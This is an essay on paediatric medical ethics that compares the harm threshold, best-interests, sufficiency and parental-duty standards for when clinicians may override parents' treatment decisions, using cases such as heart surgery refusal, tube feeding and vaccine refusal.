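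Parents' love doesn't guarantee the best choice either, because a person who tries to do what is best may fail. Archard and colleagues mention parents who conscientiously keep their children on an extreme vegan diet. They also quote an English judge who wrote that "the flattering voice of hope" amplifies parents' love and devotion, and that this affects their decisions.

The best reply is that parents only have to choose better, on the whole, than whoever would replace them. Diekema claims only that parents will usually be better situated than others. Archard and colleagues accept a version of this. The law may do well to presume that parents are the best people to raise their children, even though some are not. Parents may also do a better job if they believe they are the right people to do it, just as confidence helps with other difficult tasks.

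All of this supports a rebuttable presumption. The parents' choice stands until someone shows that it is probably worse for the child than the alternative. After that, the parents' knowledge and devotion are no longer reasons to accept their choice, even if it would do no serious harm. *Special Agents* reaches a different kind of presumption by treating parents as fiduciaries. Their right to use their own judgment lasts only as long as they fulfill their duties to the child, so neglecting the child would rebut the presumption.

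### When reasonable people disagree

Many disputes are hard because the parties value different things. *In defense of a conditional harm threshold test for paediatric decision-making* (Wilkinson, 2019) argues that this difficulty would remain even if doctors could predict exactly how much pain and pleasure a child would experience. They would still have to decide how much a life of minimal consciousness was worth, and whether it justified the discomfort of the treatment that sustained it. Thoughtful people disagree about these questions, so nobody, including a judge, can claim to know the single best course.

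A separate objection is that the term "best interests" is vague. Birchley (2016), in *The harm threshold and parents' obligation to benefit their children*, argues that "harm" is at least as indeterminate in genuine dilemmas. McDougall, Gillam's co-editor, replied that supporters of the harm threshold can concede this because their main arguments are about what is right and do not depend on the threshold being easy to apply.

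The argument from disagreement runs roughly as follows:

1. Parents and doctors disagree about which treatment is best because they hold different but reasonable values.
2. The state should not favor one set of reasonable values over another.
3. So the parents should decide.

Archard and colleagues object that the conclusion does not follow. The second premise, that the state should stay neutral between citizens, comes from liberal political philosophers such as John Rawls, who thought that free citizens would inevitably disagree about how to live. If neutrality rules out imposing the doctors' values on a child, it equally rules out imposing the parents'. Wilkinson and Savulescu have written elsewhere that people should defer to parents "*just* because there is reasonable disagreement," and Archard and colleagues respond that disagreement alone gives no reason to prefer either side.

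Auckland and Goold argue that letting parents decide respects the variety of values in a society because it enables parents to pass on their own views and religious commitments to their children. Archard and colleagues answer that choosing a medical treatment is not much like bringing a child up in a tradition. They are right about most treatments, because a baby learns nothing about her parents' values from their choice of heart surgery. Ritual circumcision is an exception, since for many families the procedure itself brings a boy into a religious community. But few of the disputes that reach an ethics committee involve procedures like this, and liberals disagree about whether parents may pass on their values at all.

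Wilkinson and Savulescu reply, more convincingly, that someone has to decide. Continuing the current treatment is also a decision that depends on values, even if it looks neutral. After the child, the outcome will affect the parents most. They will provide years of care if the child lives and do most of the grieving if the child dies. Wilkinson and Savulescu argue that it would be unfair for doctors or courts to impose their own values on a family in that position. This does favor parents, but because of their stake in the outcome. The disagreement only explains why neither option was already favored.

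The argument also applies only to disagreements about values. Jaylen's parents want to treat his Crohn's disease with an elimination diet and avoid infliximab. Whether the diet will control his inflammation is a factual question, and Archard and colleagues would let medical expertise settle it. If his parents are wrong about this, respect for their values is no reason to accept the diet. How to weigh a small risk to his health decades from now against stunted growth today is partly a question of values, and his parents have a better claim to be heard on it.

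The argument from uncertainty supports only a narrow zone. Wilkinson excludes refusing a blood transfusion for an injured child, because there is no reasonable disagreement about the benefits. He includes refusing life-prolonging treatment for a newborn with a severe brain injury, because the benefit is uncertain. He also includes refusing immunization against a common childhood illness, although he describes the benefit as certain but small. If people should tolerate that refusal, the reason is that little is at stake, rather than uncertainty about whether the child would be better off immunized.

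The zone of parental discretion is supposed to protect suboptimal choices. The argument from reasonable disagreement covers only the hardest cases, where nobody can identify the best option and so nobody can say that the parents have chosen less than the best. Parents who make a slightly worse choice when the best option is clear would need a different defense.

### What the rest of the family needs

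Treatment decisions also affect parents and siblings, whose interests count too. Someone has to weigh these interests against the patient's, and Diekema thinks parents can usually do so better than an outsider. This weighing can make a difference only if parents are sometimes free to choose what is worse for the patient. Unlike the arguments from knowledge and disagreement, this one directly justifies choosing less than the best.

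Wilkinson and Savulescu's most persuasive case for the harm threshold involves such interests. Adam, whom they also invented, is six. The car accident that killed his mother left him in a persistent vegetative state, and his father has devoted himself to caring for him at home ever since. Adam needs a feeding tube but no other invasive treatment, and a legal settlement covers the cost, so caring for him deprives no other patient. His doctor concludes that he will never recover and asks a court for permission to stop feeding him. His father accepts that Adam is unlikely to improve but wants to keep looking after him, for Adam's sake and his dead wife's.

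As Wilkinson and Savulescu read English law, a child in this condition has no interest in continued treatment, so the feeding would have to stop. They think the law would be wrong, because the feeding does Adam no harm. But if Adam has no interest in staying alive, stopping would not harm him either, and the harm threshold would allow either choice. The effect on his father then decides the case. The father claims no special knowledge of Adam's prospects, and the doctors are not missing any facts. If it would be cruel to take Adam from him when Adam would gain nothing from it, then parents' own interests can count in a decision about their child.

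Adam's case leaves open how much parents' interests count, because he has nothing to lose. Wilkinson and Savulescu say that these interests may tip the balance when the benefits and burdens for the child are close, but that the child should come first in a serious conflict. Ross would let parents trade away much more, as long as the child's basic needs are met.

Suppose a boy's broken leg would heal adequately at the local hospital but clearly better after three months at a specialist center in another city. His mother would lose her job if they went, and his younger sister would have to stay with relatives. On Ross's view, the mother may choose the local hospital because it will meet the boy's basic needs. If family interests count only when the options are equally good for the child, they do not support her choice, because the specialist center is clearly better for him. Wilkinson and Savulescu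 would presumably let her refuse anyway, since they hold that only harm justifies overruling parents. Their harm threshold would then allow choices that their own appeal to the family's interests does not justify.

One worry is that parents who weigh the family's interests are weighing their own against those of a child who cannot object. Wilkinson imagines parents who refuse surgery because it would interfere with their careers. He answers that the harm threshold rules out refusal if it would seriously harm the child. The worry remains below that threshold, but giving the child's interests absolute priority would be worse. It would also be impossible in a family with two children, since what is best for one is often not best for the other.

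The argument is probably most relevant to parents who provide intensive care at home. *What's in It for the Kid?* suggests giving parents of children with severe neurological impairments broader discretion, so they can choose options that fit their capacities and their family's circumstances. It also notes that several suboptimal decisions may together have an effect even if one alone has no measurable effect. For example, declining an extra therapy session one month does little harm, but parents can decline for the same reason every month, and the harm may add up.

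This supports a fairly wide zone of discretion when a treatment would place a heavy burden on the family, and almost none when the burden would be small. Parents who refuse a single injection that their daughter needs, for example, cannot plausibly justify the refusal by citing her brother's needs.

### Schools, dinners and injections

Parents often make second-best choices outside medicine. They cook unhealthy dinners, allow too much screen time and send their children to the worse of two schools, and the state leaves them alone unless the result is significantly harmful. If medical decisions are not relevantly different, doctors and courts should be equally tolerant. Wilkinson calls this "simple ethical consistency," and he finds the same tolerance in much of medicine. Newborns routinely receive an injection of vitamin K to prevent a rare but life-threatening bleeding disorder. Doctors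 try to persuade parents who refuse it, but do not normally start child protection proceedings. They also let parents give their children complementary medicines that have no plausible benefit, as long as these do no harm.

Archard and colleagues criticize a related comparison between treatment disputes and child protection. They argue that the bar for taking children into care is rightly higher because doing so radically changes the family's life. Officials may monitor the home, and parents may lose their rights over the child, sometimes permanently. Ordering one course of treatment is a much smaller intrusion, so a lower threshold may be appropriate. Parents who bring a sick child to a hospital and then reject the advice also differ from parents who never seek help. This reply does not refute Wilkinson's main comparison. No one would force parents to change an ordinary school or diet merely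 because a better one was available, even if the order affected nothing else in the family's life.

The difficulty of enforcement explains much of the state's tolerance for parents who choose less than the best. Inspecting every kitchen for bad dinners would be expensive and oppressive, and Wilkinson counts the cost of legal proceedings among the reasons for accepting refusals in medicine. Inspection is not an obstacle when a child is in hospital, because she is already under observation. But the state does not require the best even where it can easily see what parents have chosen. Officials already know which school a child attends, and they still do not make her parents switch to a better one.

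A deeper problem is that society could also become consistent by restricting parents more in other areas. Swift, in *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion*, argues that society gets parents' rights "not just marginally but massively wrong" and treats children almost as their parents' property. One of his main examples is the freedom to choose a school. If he is right, that freedom does not help justify a similar one in medicine. The argument from consistency would give parents as wide a zone in medicine as they ought to have elsewhere, but it does not establish how wide that is.

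### Intimacy and intrusion

Swift starts from the claim, shared by supporters of the zone, that families need some freedom from outsiders to flourish. Children need close relationships with particular adults, and constant outside direction would spoil those relationships. Outsiders should therefore leave parents some room, even though parents will make some second-best choices.

Calling family life private does not by itself justify parental discretion. Archard and colleagues note that "private" can mean either out of public view or beyond the state's proper concern. Much of what happens at home, including domestic violence, is out of public view, but that does not put it beyond regulation. Justifying parental discretion requires showing that regulating a particular choice would damage something worth protecting.

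Swift and the philosopher Harry Brighouse try to identify what that is by asking why children should have parents at all. Well-run state institutions could provide food, clothing and physical safety, but Swift argues that children learn self-control, empathy and eventually the ability to think for themselves by loving and identifying with an adult who also has authority over them. This works only if the adult is fairly spontaneous and acts on her own judgment. A mother who chose bedtime stories by following an official manual would be a worse mother, however good the stories were. Children therefore need their parents to have some unmonitored discretion.

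On this view, parents have whatever rights over their children benefit the children. These can include the right to choose less than the best, because a freedom can be good for a child even when some uses of it are not. For example, if the only way to prevent every bad dinner were to have an inspector at the table, the child would be better off without the inspector.

Adults' interests play a smaller part. Swift thinks that even if robots could raise children as well as parents do, or a bit better, adults would have a reasonable complaint if the state banned parenting. For many people, raising a child is one of the most valuable things in life because they look after someone who depends on them. This interest helps explain why the state need not match every child with the best available parent, but it does not expand what parents may do to their children. Brighouse and Swift (2015), in *Advantage,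 Authority, Autonomy and Continuity*, describe the content of parents' rights as exclusively child-centered.

The philosopher Sarah Stroud replied that if someone very much wants to do something with her life, this alone creates a moral presumption in favor of letting her do it. Brighouse and Swift answer that it depends on what she wants to do. Raising a child involves controlling a person who has not agreed to it, and wanting to control someone is not a reason to be allowed to. That seems a good answer to a parent who wants to raise her child however she likes, but a weaker one to a parent who just wants to keep her job. Brighouse and Swift accept that parents may be permitted to pursue their own projects in ways that affect their children, and deny only that being a parent is what gives them that permission.

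On this account, the width of the zone depends on the kind of decision. Brighouse and Swift distinguish micro-authority, the daily regulation and discipline of a child, from macro-authority over big decisions such as where she goes to school and whether she attends religious services. They think families could keep nearly everything valuable about their relationships even if parents had much less say over the big decisions than they do now. Serious medical decisions seem to be among the big ones. Swift remarks that giving a child medicine on a doctor's instructions is unlikely to spoil the relationship, because the parent is still acting out of love.

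This would give parents plenty of latitude over how to fit a treatment into family life but little over whether the child gets an important operation. The parents of the girl recovering from appendicitis have a good case for wanting her home for her brother's football final, since going to the match together is part of the life that the theory protects. Parents who refuse a one-off transfusion because of their own beliefs have a much weaker case. The surgeon needs their cooperation for only a day, and afterward they can raise their child as they did before.

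Brighouse and Swift add a qualification that matters for long treatments. They doubt that close relationships can thrive if parents have to raise their children in ways they consider deeply misguided. A court could order tube feeding for the girl with cerebral palsy, but her parents would have to carry it out several times a day for years. If they came to feel that every feeding went against their better judgment, the order could damage the relationship she depends on. On this view, parents should have more discretion over a treatment they must give at home than over one a hospital can give without them.

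Others have used the value of intimacy to justify a far wider zone. Ferdinand Schoeman, writing in the 1980s, argued for limiting parents' authority only where the child would suffer "extreme, irremediable and obvious harm." Birchley, who quotes this, calls such limits somewhat platitudinous. Swift objects that intimacy in general cannot justify so much power, because adults can have intimate relationships without controlling anyone. Children need something more specific from their parents, and most of it does not require parents to make the final decision about surgery.

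Gillam's zone has the same lower boundary, probable significant harm, for every kind of decision, but these arguments do not justify drawing it at the same place each time. Parents who refuse a demanding treatment that they would have to give at home can appeal both to the needs of the rest of the family and to their relationship with the child. Parents who refuse a simple injection can say that they know their child and want the best for her, but if the doctor shows that she would be somewhat better off with it, only the argument from consistency still supports them. It may still be right to leave them alone, because forcing a small benefit on a family usually does more harm than good, but that reason would apply even if parents had no special right to decide.

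## What marks the edge: harm, inadequate care or breach of duty

Gillam's zone ends where a parental choice would probably cause the child significant harm. The Melbourne authors define harm as a large setback to the child's interests taken together. They follow Feinberg, who used "interests" for the separate things a person has a stake in and the singular "interest" for how well they are all advancing together. An operation sets back a girl's interest in an intact body and, for a week or two, her interest in being free from pain. If it also gives her many more years of life, it does not harm her, because it leaves her much better off overall.

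Stewart reproduces a list of nine interests that matter in health care. Four concern the child's body and mind: freedom from pain, an intact body, good psychological function and "the maximum possible lifespan." The other five concern how she lives: happiness, play, school, life at home and close relationships.

To judge a choice, clinicians estimate how far each option would advance or set back these interests. They then compare the child's overall well-being under the parents' option and under the alternative. If she would be much worse off under the parents' option, that is a significant setback. How likely the setback has to be is a separate question. The authors have no formula for adding up the interests and accept that clinicians will always have to use judgment.

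The list only slightly reduces the need for that judgment. The interests have no weights, so two clinicians can agree on every fact about a child and still disagree over whether three more years of life are worth having if the child spends them in a hospital. Pickering asks what interests a very young baby has. A ten-day-old can feel pain, but his interest in school is an interest in a future he may not reach. Whether a child has suffered a setback can depend on how the list is worded. Stewart also shows a 2014 list by Binik, on which a child must be in "reasonably good health." A girl whose illness will take a year off the end of her life may well meet that standard. On the Melbourne list, however, she has suffered a setback because she will not have the maximum possible lifespan, and somebody has to decide how large that setback is.

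*Baby W and the Fraught Landscape of Paediatric Medical Decision-Making* (Impact Ethics, 2023) argues that when a decision depends on something as personal as quality of life, nobody can determine the size of the zone without the parents' views. This is plausible when judging how much some harms and benefits matter. Parents who have fed their daughter for ten years, for example, know what meals mean to her. But if parents decided how much every harm and benefit counted, none of their choices could fall outside the zone, because they could always give little weight to any harm to the child.

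### The baby with the malformed heart

Pickering gives an example of parents refusing heart surgery, adapted from the first page of *When Doctors and Parents Disagree*. Baby P is ten days old and was born at 26 weeks. He has hypoplastic left heart syndrome, in which the left side of the heart is too small to pump enough blood around the body. Surgeons normally treat it with a series of operations over several years. His doctors think surgery would be hard on him at first but good for him in the long run. His parents refuse, although he will probably die within a month without surgery and might reach adulthood with it.

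Almost everyone would say that the refusal harms Baby P, but harm is a setback and has to be measured against a baseline. If the baseline is his current condition, his parents have not set him back, because he had the same fatal heart defect before they refused treatment. They have only declined to improve his prospects. If we instead compare his condition in a month with his condition today, he is worse off because he will be dead. But by that comparison, a child who dies despite the best possible treatment is also worse off, and her parents did not harm her by agreeing to the treatment.

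The Melbourne authors avoid both problems by comparing the parents' choice with the alternative the doctors suggest. Refusal leaves Baby P far worse off than surgery probably would, so it is outside the zone. The parents of the child who died despite treatment did her no harm, because no better option existed.

This baseline makes harm a broader idea than the word suggests. In their article on the 24-week baby, Gillam and colleagues describe causing harm as "more than just failing to maximise the child's well-being." With this baseline, though, the two differ only in degree. Parents who choose an option slightly worse than the doctors' have merely chosen less than the best, but if the option is much worse, they have harmed their child, even if all they did was turn down help. The harm test is therefore close to a best interests test with a margin of tolerance. Clinicians compare the options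 in much the same way, but they override the parents only if the gap is large.

The edge also moves as medicine improves. At a hospital where nobody could perform the operations or arrange them elsewhere, Baby P's parents could choose comfort care without harming him. That seems right, but the same reasoning gives stranger results for children who are already doing well. Suppose a new drug would let healthy people live to 120. Parents who declined it for their healthy daughter would set back her interest in living as long as possible, because she would lose decades of life. By the Melbourne comparison they might have harmed her significantly, yet many people would hesitate to have a court require the drug for a girl who can already expect a long and healthy life.

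### Is harm any clearer than best interests?

Birchley thinks replacing "best interests" with "harm" only renames the difficulty. His main evidence in *Harm is all you need?* comes from English care cases, where courts do apply a harm test. He compares four cases in which childless couples living in Britain sought unconventional fertility treatment at clinics in Africa. The women went through what they believed was labor and came home with babies who, according to DNA tests, were not theirs. All the couples seemed to be exemplary carers. One judge permanently removed the child, partly because he would grow up believing his birth was a miracle and might be devastated to learn the truth. In two other cases, the press reported that the couple or the woman kept the baby. The judge in one of these found that someone other than the couple had harmed the child.

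McDougall concedes the point but does not think it defeats the harm threshold, and she argues that both sides need a fuller account of children's interests. Saunders goes further and argues that harm cannot be less clear than best interests. Working out a child's best interests requires considering both harms and benefits, so best interests is at least as vague as harm and may be vaguer. This argument works only if harm excludes lost benefits. The Melbourne definition includes them, since it counts the adulthood that Baby P would miss as part of the harm. Clinicians using that definition must weigh the same goods and also decide how big a gap is significant. The harm test is still often easier to apply, because a rough comparison is enough when the gap is very large or very small, though medium-sized gaps remain hard to judge.

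### Care that is good enough

Saunders agrees with Diekema that parents need not do what is best for their child, but he would let others step in when a parental decision is inadequate, rather than using harm as the threshold. He calls this a sufficiency threshold. Diekema had quoted several commentators who he thought were already using a harm threshold. Saunders points out that only one of the passages mentions harm. The others refer to what is minimal, tolerable or adequate, and he sees no reason to equate those words with avoiding harm.

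Saunders first argues that a choice can be harmful without justifying interference. Suppose a family moves to another city for work. The son has to change schools and leave his friends, which makes him worse off than he was before and than he would have been if they had stayed. The harm might be significant. But as long as the son still has a good life on the whole, Saunders thinks nobody has a reason to interfere.

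Clinicians using the five questions would probably also allow the move. Even if it counted as significant harm, forbidding it could cost the parents their income and hurt the boy more. But this reasoning treats the move as an intolerable choice that is allowed only because stopping it would do more harm, when most people would call it an ordinary decision that parents are entitled to make. The example is a good objection to using harm alone to mark the edge of the zone.

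Saunders's explanation of the example is less convincing because it relies on whether the child's life is adequate. Whether the parents' care is adequate would be a better test. The Melbourne team, writing in The Conversation, put refusing the physiotherapy that a child needs to walk again outside the zone. But a child who uses a wheelchair can have a very good life, so if a good life on the whole were enough, her parents could refuse the physiotherapy for no reason. The move seems tolerable partly because the parents had a good reason for it, and because few people think parents must plan their careers around a child's friendships.

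Saunders also argues that care can be inadequate without harming the child. If parents have a duty to benefit their children, parents who make a child neither better nor worse off fail in that duty, and the failure may justify intervention. He admits that this is harder to illustrate, because people tend to call any serious failure of care a harm. Baby P would be an example if harm were measured against his present condition, since his parents leave him exactly as ill as he was.

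The Melbourne authors can answer that example, because they compare Baby P's fate with what surgery would probably do for him. Probably no example would work against them, because overriding parents for a child's sake makes sense only if it will leave the child better off, and then the parents' choice leaves her worse off than some alternative. Saunders can still say that when care is inadequate, a small setback is enough to justify overriding the parents.

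Saunders's last argument is against rescuing the harm threshold by counting a parental choice as harmful only when others may stop it. People often talk this way. They say that parents who do not feed their daughter harm her, but they do not say this of strangers, who are not feeding her either. Saunders replies that if "harmful" just means "bad enough to stop," harm cannot explain why stopping the parents is justified. If harm means something independent, there is no reason to assume that the harmful choices are exactly the ones others may stop.

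Gillam comes close to circularity when she asks whether a decision is "bad enough" to warrant overriding it, but she does not define harm as whatever warrants overriding. Clinicians can compare a baby's two possible futures and estimate the size of the setback without assuming anything about whether to intervene. However, Gillam has no independent way of telling when a setback is large enough to be "significant." Her definition still makes the size of the child's loss decisive and the parents' motives irrelevant. But in a borderline case, clinicians who disagree about overriding the parents will probably disagree, for the same reasons, about whether the harm is significant.

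"Adequate" has the same weakness as "harm". Care has to be adequate for something, and if "adequate" just means good enough to avoid interference, Saunders's threshold explains no more than the harm threshold does. He does not claim that his standard is less vague. He also leaves open whether it is absolute, and so presumably the same for every child, or relative to the best care available in each case.

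Both versions can give a different result from the harm test. Suppose again that clinicians could score a child's prospects out of 100 and that a shortfall of 30 counted as significant harm. Maya would score 95 with the recommended treatment and 60 with her parents' choice. Ben, who is much sicker, would score 40 and 20. Under the harm test, Maya's parents are outside the zone because their choice falls 35 points short, while Ben's are inside it because theirs falls only 20 short. If adequate care instead means a score of at least 50, Maya's parents are inside the zone and Ben's are outside it. But Ben could not have reached 50 whatever his parents chose, so an absolute standard needs an exception for parents who cannot do any better.

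A relative standard does not have this problem. If adequate care means at least 60% of the best available score, Maya's parents pass with 63% and Ben's fail with 50%. But like the Melbourne test, this standard compares a decision with an alternative, and it differs only in measuring the gap as a proportion. Saunders seems to lean toward a relative standard when he writes of decisions that fall "so far short of the ideal as to be bad." If so, his threshold is closer than he suggests to the one he rejects.

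He also mentions a practical reason to avoid the word "harm": parents may hear it as an accusation. Birchley reports that English judges no longer describe religious refusals of life-saving blood transfusions as harm, perhaps because they do not want to condemn the parents. But "inadequate" hardly seems kinder, since it criticizes the parents' care, while a doctor can say that a choice would harm a child without criticizing the parents.

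### What parents owe their children

The cases of the family move and the physiotherapy both suggest that parents' duties to their child matter. Taylor (2023), in *The harm threshold and Mill's harm principle*, reaches a similar conclusion through Mill, whom Diekema cites to support his own threshold.

Diekema cites both Mill and Feinberg, but their principles differ. Feinberg thought preventing harm to others was always a good reason for a criminal law, which leaves room for other good reasons. Mill thought it was the only purpose for which society could rightfully use force against someone. Taylor argues that Diekema needs Mill's stricter principle, because Diekema claims that the state may override parents only if serious harm is likely. Saunders reads Diekema as closer to Feinberg, but Taylor replies that Feinberg's principle is too weak to rule out interference with suboptimal choices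 that are unlikely to cause serious harm.

On Taylor's reading, Mill does not support Diekema either. Mill summed up *On Liberty* in two maxims. The first is that people are not accountable to society for actions that concern only themselves. The second is that they are accountable for actions that damage other people's interests, and society may punish them if it thinks its protection requires it. Taylor takes this to mean that harm settles whether society has jurisdiction over an action, but not whether it is justified in intervening. Mill also did not mean only serious harm. His examples include assault and theft, but also failing to testify for another person and failing to educate one's children.

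Taylor draws the justification from Mill's account of duty. Some duties, such as the duty to love one's child, do not seem to require any specific act. Others require a specific act for a particular person, who then has a right to it. Parents' general duty to protect their daughter's health becomes specific when she falls ill and doctors have a safe and effective treatment. If her parents breach that duty and she suffers harm, the state is justified in intervening, even if the harm is small. It may still decide not to, for instance because enforcing the duty would do more harm than good.

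The two standards can disagree when the harm is minor. Suppose a boy in the hospital has a painful ear infection that will clear up in three days. A safe painkiller would let him sleep, but his father refuses it because he thinks pain builds character. Three bad nights are not a large setback, so the refusal is inside Gillam's zone. It is outside Taylor's, because parents have a clear duty to relieve their child's pain when they easily can. If the boy instead suffered just as much because his father took him on a long journey to his grandmother's funeral, his father would probably have breached no duty. Taylor's standard likewise explains why parents may move to another city for work, even if the move is hard on their son.

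Taylor thinks the law already enforces some duties of this kind. She cites laws against smacking, since a single smack is hardly a serious harm in Diekema's sense. One such example would refute the claim that only serious harm justifies intervention. But this one is more controversial than she suggests, because parents in much of the United States may lawfully smack their children. Her other example is compulsory immunization, which also protects other people, so it may not be justified by a duty to the child. Compulsory schooling is a better example. A ten-year-old who misses a month of lessons suffers no serious harm, yet the law can require her parents to send her. Diekema could reply that a general rule about schooling intrudes less than an order overriding one family's decision about treatment.

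Saunders's charge of circularity also applies to Taylor. Taylor quotes Mill's remark that a duty "may be exacted from a person, as one exacts a debt," and Mill added that people do not call something a duty unless they think it might be exacted. If that is what "duty" means, a breach of duty cannot explain why the state may enforce it. Taylor therefore needs an account of what parents owe that does not depend on what the state may enforce. She begins by pointing out that children cannot protect themselves and rely on their parents for care that nobody else is expected to provide. This explains why parents have demanding duties, but it does not establish whether they must agree to a third round of chemotherapy or spend three months in another city for a better operation.

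If Taylor is right about Mill, the harm threshold loses one source of support but may have others. Saunders argues that people can be confident in a moral principle before they know which theory justifies it, and the argument from family intimacy does not depend on Mill.

Taylor's view is also less intrusive than it first appears. She counts education, counseling and support for parents as forms of intervention, so a small breach might justify only a conversation with a nurse. The hospital might also choose not to contest the father's decision about a painkiller. If it did contest it, he would have grounds for complaint under Diekema's threshold but not under Taylor's view.

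### The feeding tube under each standard

The three standards lead to different conclusions about the girl with cerebral palsy whose parents refuse a feeding tube, partly because they fear she will become too heavy to look after at home. In Stewart's version, she is an eleven-year-old called Holly. She coughs, chokes and brings food back up when she eats. She is on the 10th percentile for length but far below the 3rd for weight, and has little or no fat under her skin.

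Under the harm test, clinicians compare Holly's life with the tube and without it. The tube would improve her nutrition and might lengthen her life, but she would need an operation and might lose the pleasure of eating. If she could still live at home, refusing the tube looks like a large setback. *When Doctors and Parents Disagree* also counts her home and her time with her siblings, since the tube would make her gain weight whether or not her parents agreed to it. If the weight gain really meant moving into residential care, her life with the tube might be little better than without it, and the refusal would be inside the zone.

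Saunders's threshold leads to a different conclusion if adequacy is absolute, because a girl this thin is not getting enough food, whatever the alternatives. If adequacy is relative, staying thin at home may be adequate when the only other option is an institution.

The result under Taylor's standard depends on what Holly's parents owe her. Parents have a clear duty to feed their child, and these parents are trying to do so by mouth. If they could care for Holly at a heavier weight with a hoist and some paid help, they probably have a duty to accept the feeding tube. Nobody is obliged to do the impossible, so if they could not manage, it is harder to say that they have breached a duty.

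The table adds a milder version, in which Holly is only slightly underweight and the tube would make her a little healthier.

| Holly's situation | Large setback | Inadequate care | Breach of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely undernourished; could live at home with the tube | Outside the zone | Outside | Outside |
| Severely undernourished; would have to leave home with the tube | Probably inside | Outside if adequacy is absolute, probably inside if it is relative | Inside if her parents truly could not care for her |
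| Slightly underweight; could live at home with the tube | Inside | Inside | Outside if her parents owe her the tube |

In the mildest case, only Taylor's standard could justify intervention, and perhaps only further attempts to persuade the parents. When having the tube would mean Holly leaving home, the verdict often depends on support that other people could provide. If a social worker can get the family a hoist and a part-time carer, Holly can have the tube and stay with her parents, and their refusal is then outside the zone by all three standards.

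## How much risk the zone allows

Without a feeding tube, Holly will almost certainly stay undernourished. Many other refusals only make a bad outcome more likely, and the child may well come through unharmed. In those cases, clinicians have to decide how much risk is too much. Gillam's zone ends at "probable significant harm," while Diekema's threshold is "significant risk of serious harm." Clinicians using these two thresholds can reach opposite conclusions about the same refusal, even though the phrases sound alike.

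Suppose parents refuse antibiotics for a daughter with a severe infection, which raises her chance of dying by 10 percentage points. She will probably survive, so the refusal is inside Gillam's zone if "probable" means more likely than not. Diekema would surely put it outside, because a one-in-ten chance of death is a significant risk of serious harm.

Diekema has applied his phrase to much lower odds. In *When Parents and Providers Disagree*, he describes Taige Mueller, a five-week-old girl who came to an emergency department with a fever. The doctor estimated a 3% to 5% risk that she had a serious bacterial illness, such as meningitis or a bloodstream infection. He recommended blood and urine tests, a spinal tap, antibiotics and at least 48 hours in the hospital. Her mother agreed to some of the tests but refused the spinal tap, the treatment and the hospital stay. She wanted to take Taige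 home and bring her back if the baby looked worse. Police restrained the mother while staff completed the tests and treated Taige, and the parents later sued.

Diekema agrees with the staff that the mother's decision put Taige at significant risk of serious harm. Taige had a 3% to 5% chance of being seriously ill, and the decision added less risk than that because her mother might have brought her back in time. So for Diekema, a risk of a few percentage points or less can be significant when the possible harm is as bad as meningitis.

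Gillam's wording need not be as lenient as it sounds. The Melbourne authors ask clinicians to compare how well off the child would be overall under each option, and a child's prospects are worse as soon as she faces an extra 10% chance of death. For a newborn who could otherwise expect to live to 80, that risk means a certain loss of eight years of life expectancy. On this reading, clinicians take the odds into account when they judge the size of the setback, so the word "probable" adds little. They still need to know how large a loss of prospects is too large. Pickering asks what level of probability the tool requires, and the five questions contain no figure. Wilkinson notes that accounts of the harm threshold describe the necessary size and chance of harm differently, and he deliberately leaves the level open.

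### Unlikely but grave harm

Pickering uses vaccine refusal, which exposes a child to a small chance of grave harm, to ask whether the zone restricts parents too little. An unvaccinated child will probably never catch the disease, so refusal makes neither serious illness nor a missed benefit probable. If "probable" means more likely than not, the zone would let parents refuse every vaccine on the schedule, however deadly the diseases, as long as each disease stayed fairly rare.

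Diekema also tolerates most vaccine refusals, but his reason is that the risk is usually tiny. In a town where nearly everyone has had the measles vaccine, an unvaccinated child is unlikely to be exposed to the virus. Her parents might reasonably conclude that she is better off avoiding even the small risk of a bad reaction. Diekema makes exceptions for epidemics and for a child without tetanus immunity who has a deep, dirty wound. Even then, doctors may give only the vaccine that prevents the imminent harm, and may not add a chickenpox shot, for example. If the parents would accept another way of preventing the harm, such as quarantine, doctors should seriously consider that first.

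The tetanus case is a good reason not to read "probable" literally. Most dirty wounds do not lead to tetanus, even in people with no immunity, so on a literal reading the parents could refuse the shot. Hardly anyone would accept that, because the shot easily prevents a disease that can kill.

A vaccine refusal can also move out of the zone without any change in the child or her parents. The measles refusal is low-risk only because other families have vaccinated their children. If enough parents refuse, measles returns and each refusal becomes more dangerous. Clinicians who assess one child at a time can find every refusal in the town tolerable until an outbreak begins.

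English practice is similarly tolerant. Wilkinson reports that when people with parental authority disagree about immunization, the courts have consistently found that immunization is in the child's interests. But he thinks a court would be very unlikely to order a routine vaccination against the wishes of parents who agreed with each other and were not otherwise harming the child. A defensible limit on deadly risks therefore seems to lie in the enormous range between the risk an unvaccinated child runs in a well-vaccinated town and a figure well below 50%.

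### A survey of the public

In *Settling for second best*, Nair, Savulescu and colleagues (2017) tried to narrow this range by asking the public. They recruited 242 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them $1 each. After excluding 33 people who did not finish and 31 who failed an attention check, they had 178 valid responses.

Respondents imagined that they were health professionals treating a very premature baby. Such babies often lack surfactant, a substance that keeps the air sacs in the lungs open, and doctors can replace it with a drug. The baby had a 30% chance of dying without treatment and a 15% chance with the standard drug. The parents objected to that drug and either refused treatment altogether or asked for a substitute that added 4, 9 or 14 percentage points to the risk of death. Respondents rated on a seven-point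 scale whether they would agree to each request. Half of the respondents read that the objection was religious, and the other half that it was ethical.

Most respondents would provide the substitute that added 4 points to the baby's risk of dying, and support fell as the added risk rose. Nair and colleagues describe the majority's limit as an increase of less than 5 points, but the next substitute added 9 points, so the survey cannot show whether most people would have stopped at 5, 6 or 8. Opinion was also more divided than a single limit suggests, since about a quarter of respondents agreed or strongly agreed to provide even the substitute that added 14 points, which would almost double the risk.

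Some of the answers are hard to explain by risk. The baby had a 30% chance of dying with no treatment and a 29% chance with the worst substitute, yet respondents were more willing to accept the refusal (an average score of 3.8) than the substitute (3.5). Nair and colleagues suggest that people may see a difference between letting parents refuse something and doing something harmful at their request. Respondents may also have failed to connect the two questions or had trouble with the percentages. Trouble with the percentages would cast doubt on the 5-point limit too.

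The parents' reasons also affected the answers. At all three levels of added risk, people who read about a religious objection were more willing to provide the substitute than people who read about an ethical one. In a later part of the survey, everyone compared five sets of parents and was most accommodating to religious parents, less so to vegans, and least to parents with an irrational fear that the drug would cause an allergy. But when parents refused a blood transfusion for a severely anemic child, respondents were less accepting of a religious reason than of a non-religious one. Perhaps they disapproved of Jehovah's Witnesses, or thought that infected blood was a more plausible worry. None of these reasons changes the child's odds, so they would not count under the five questions.

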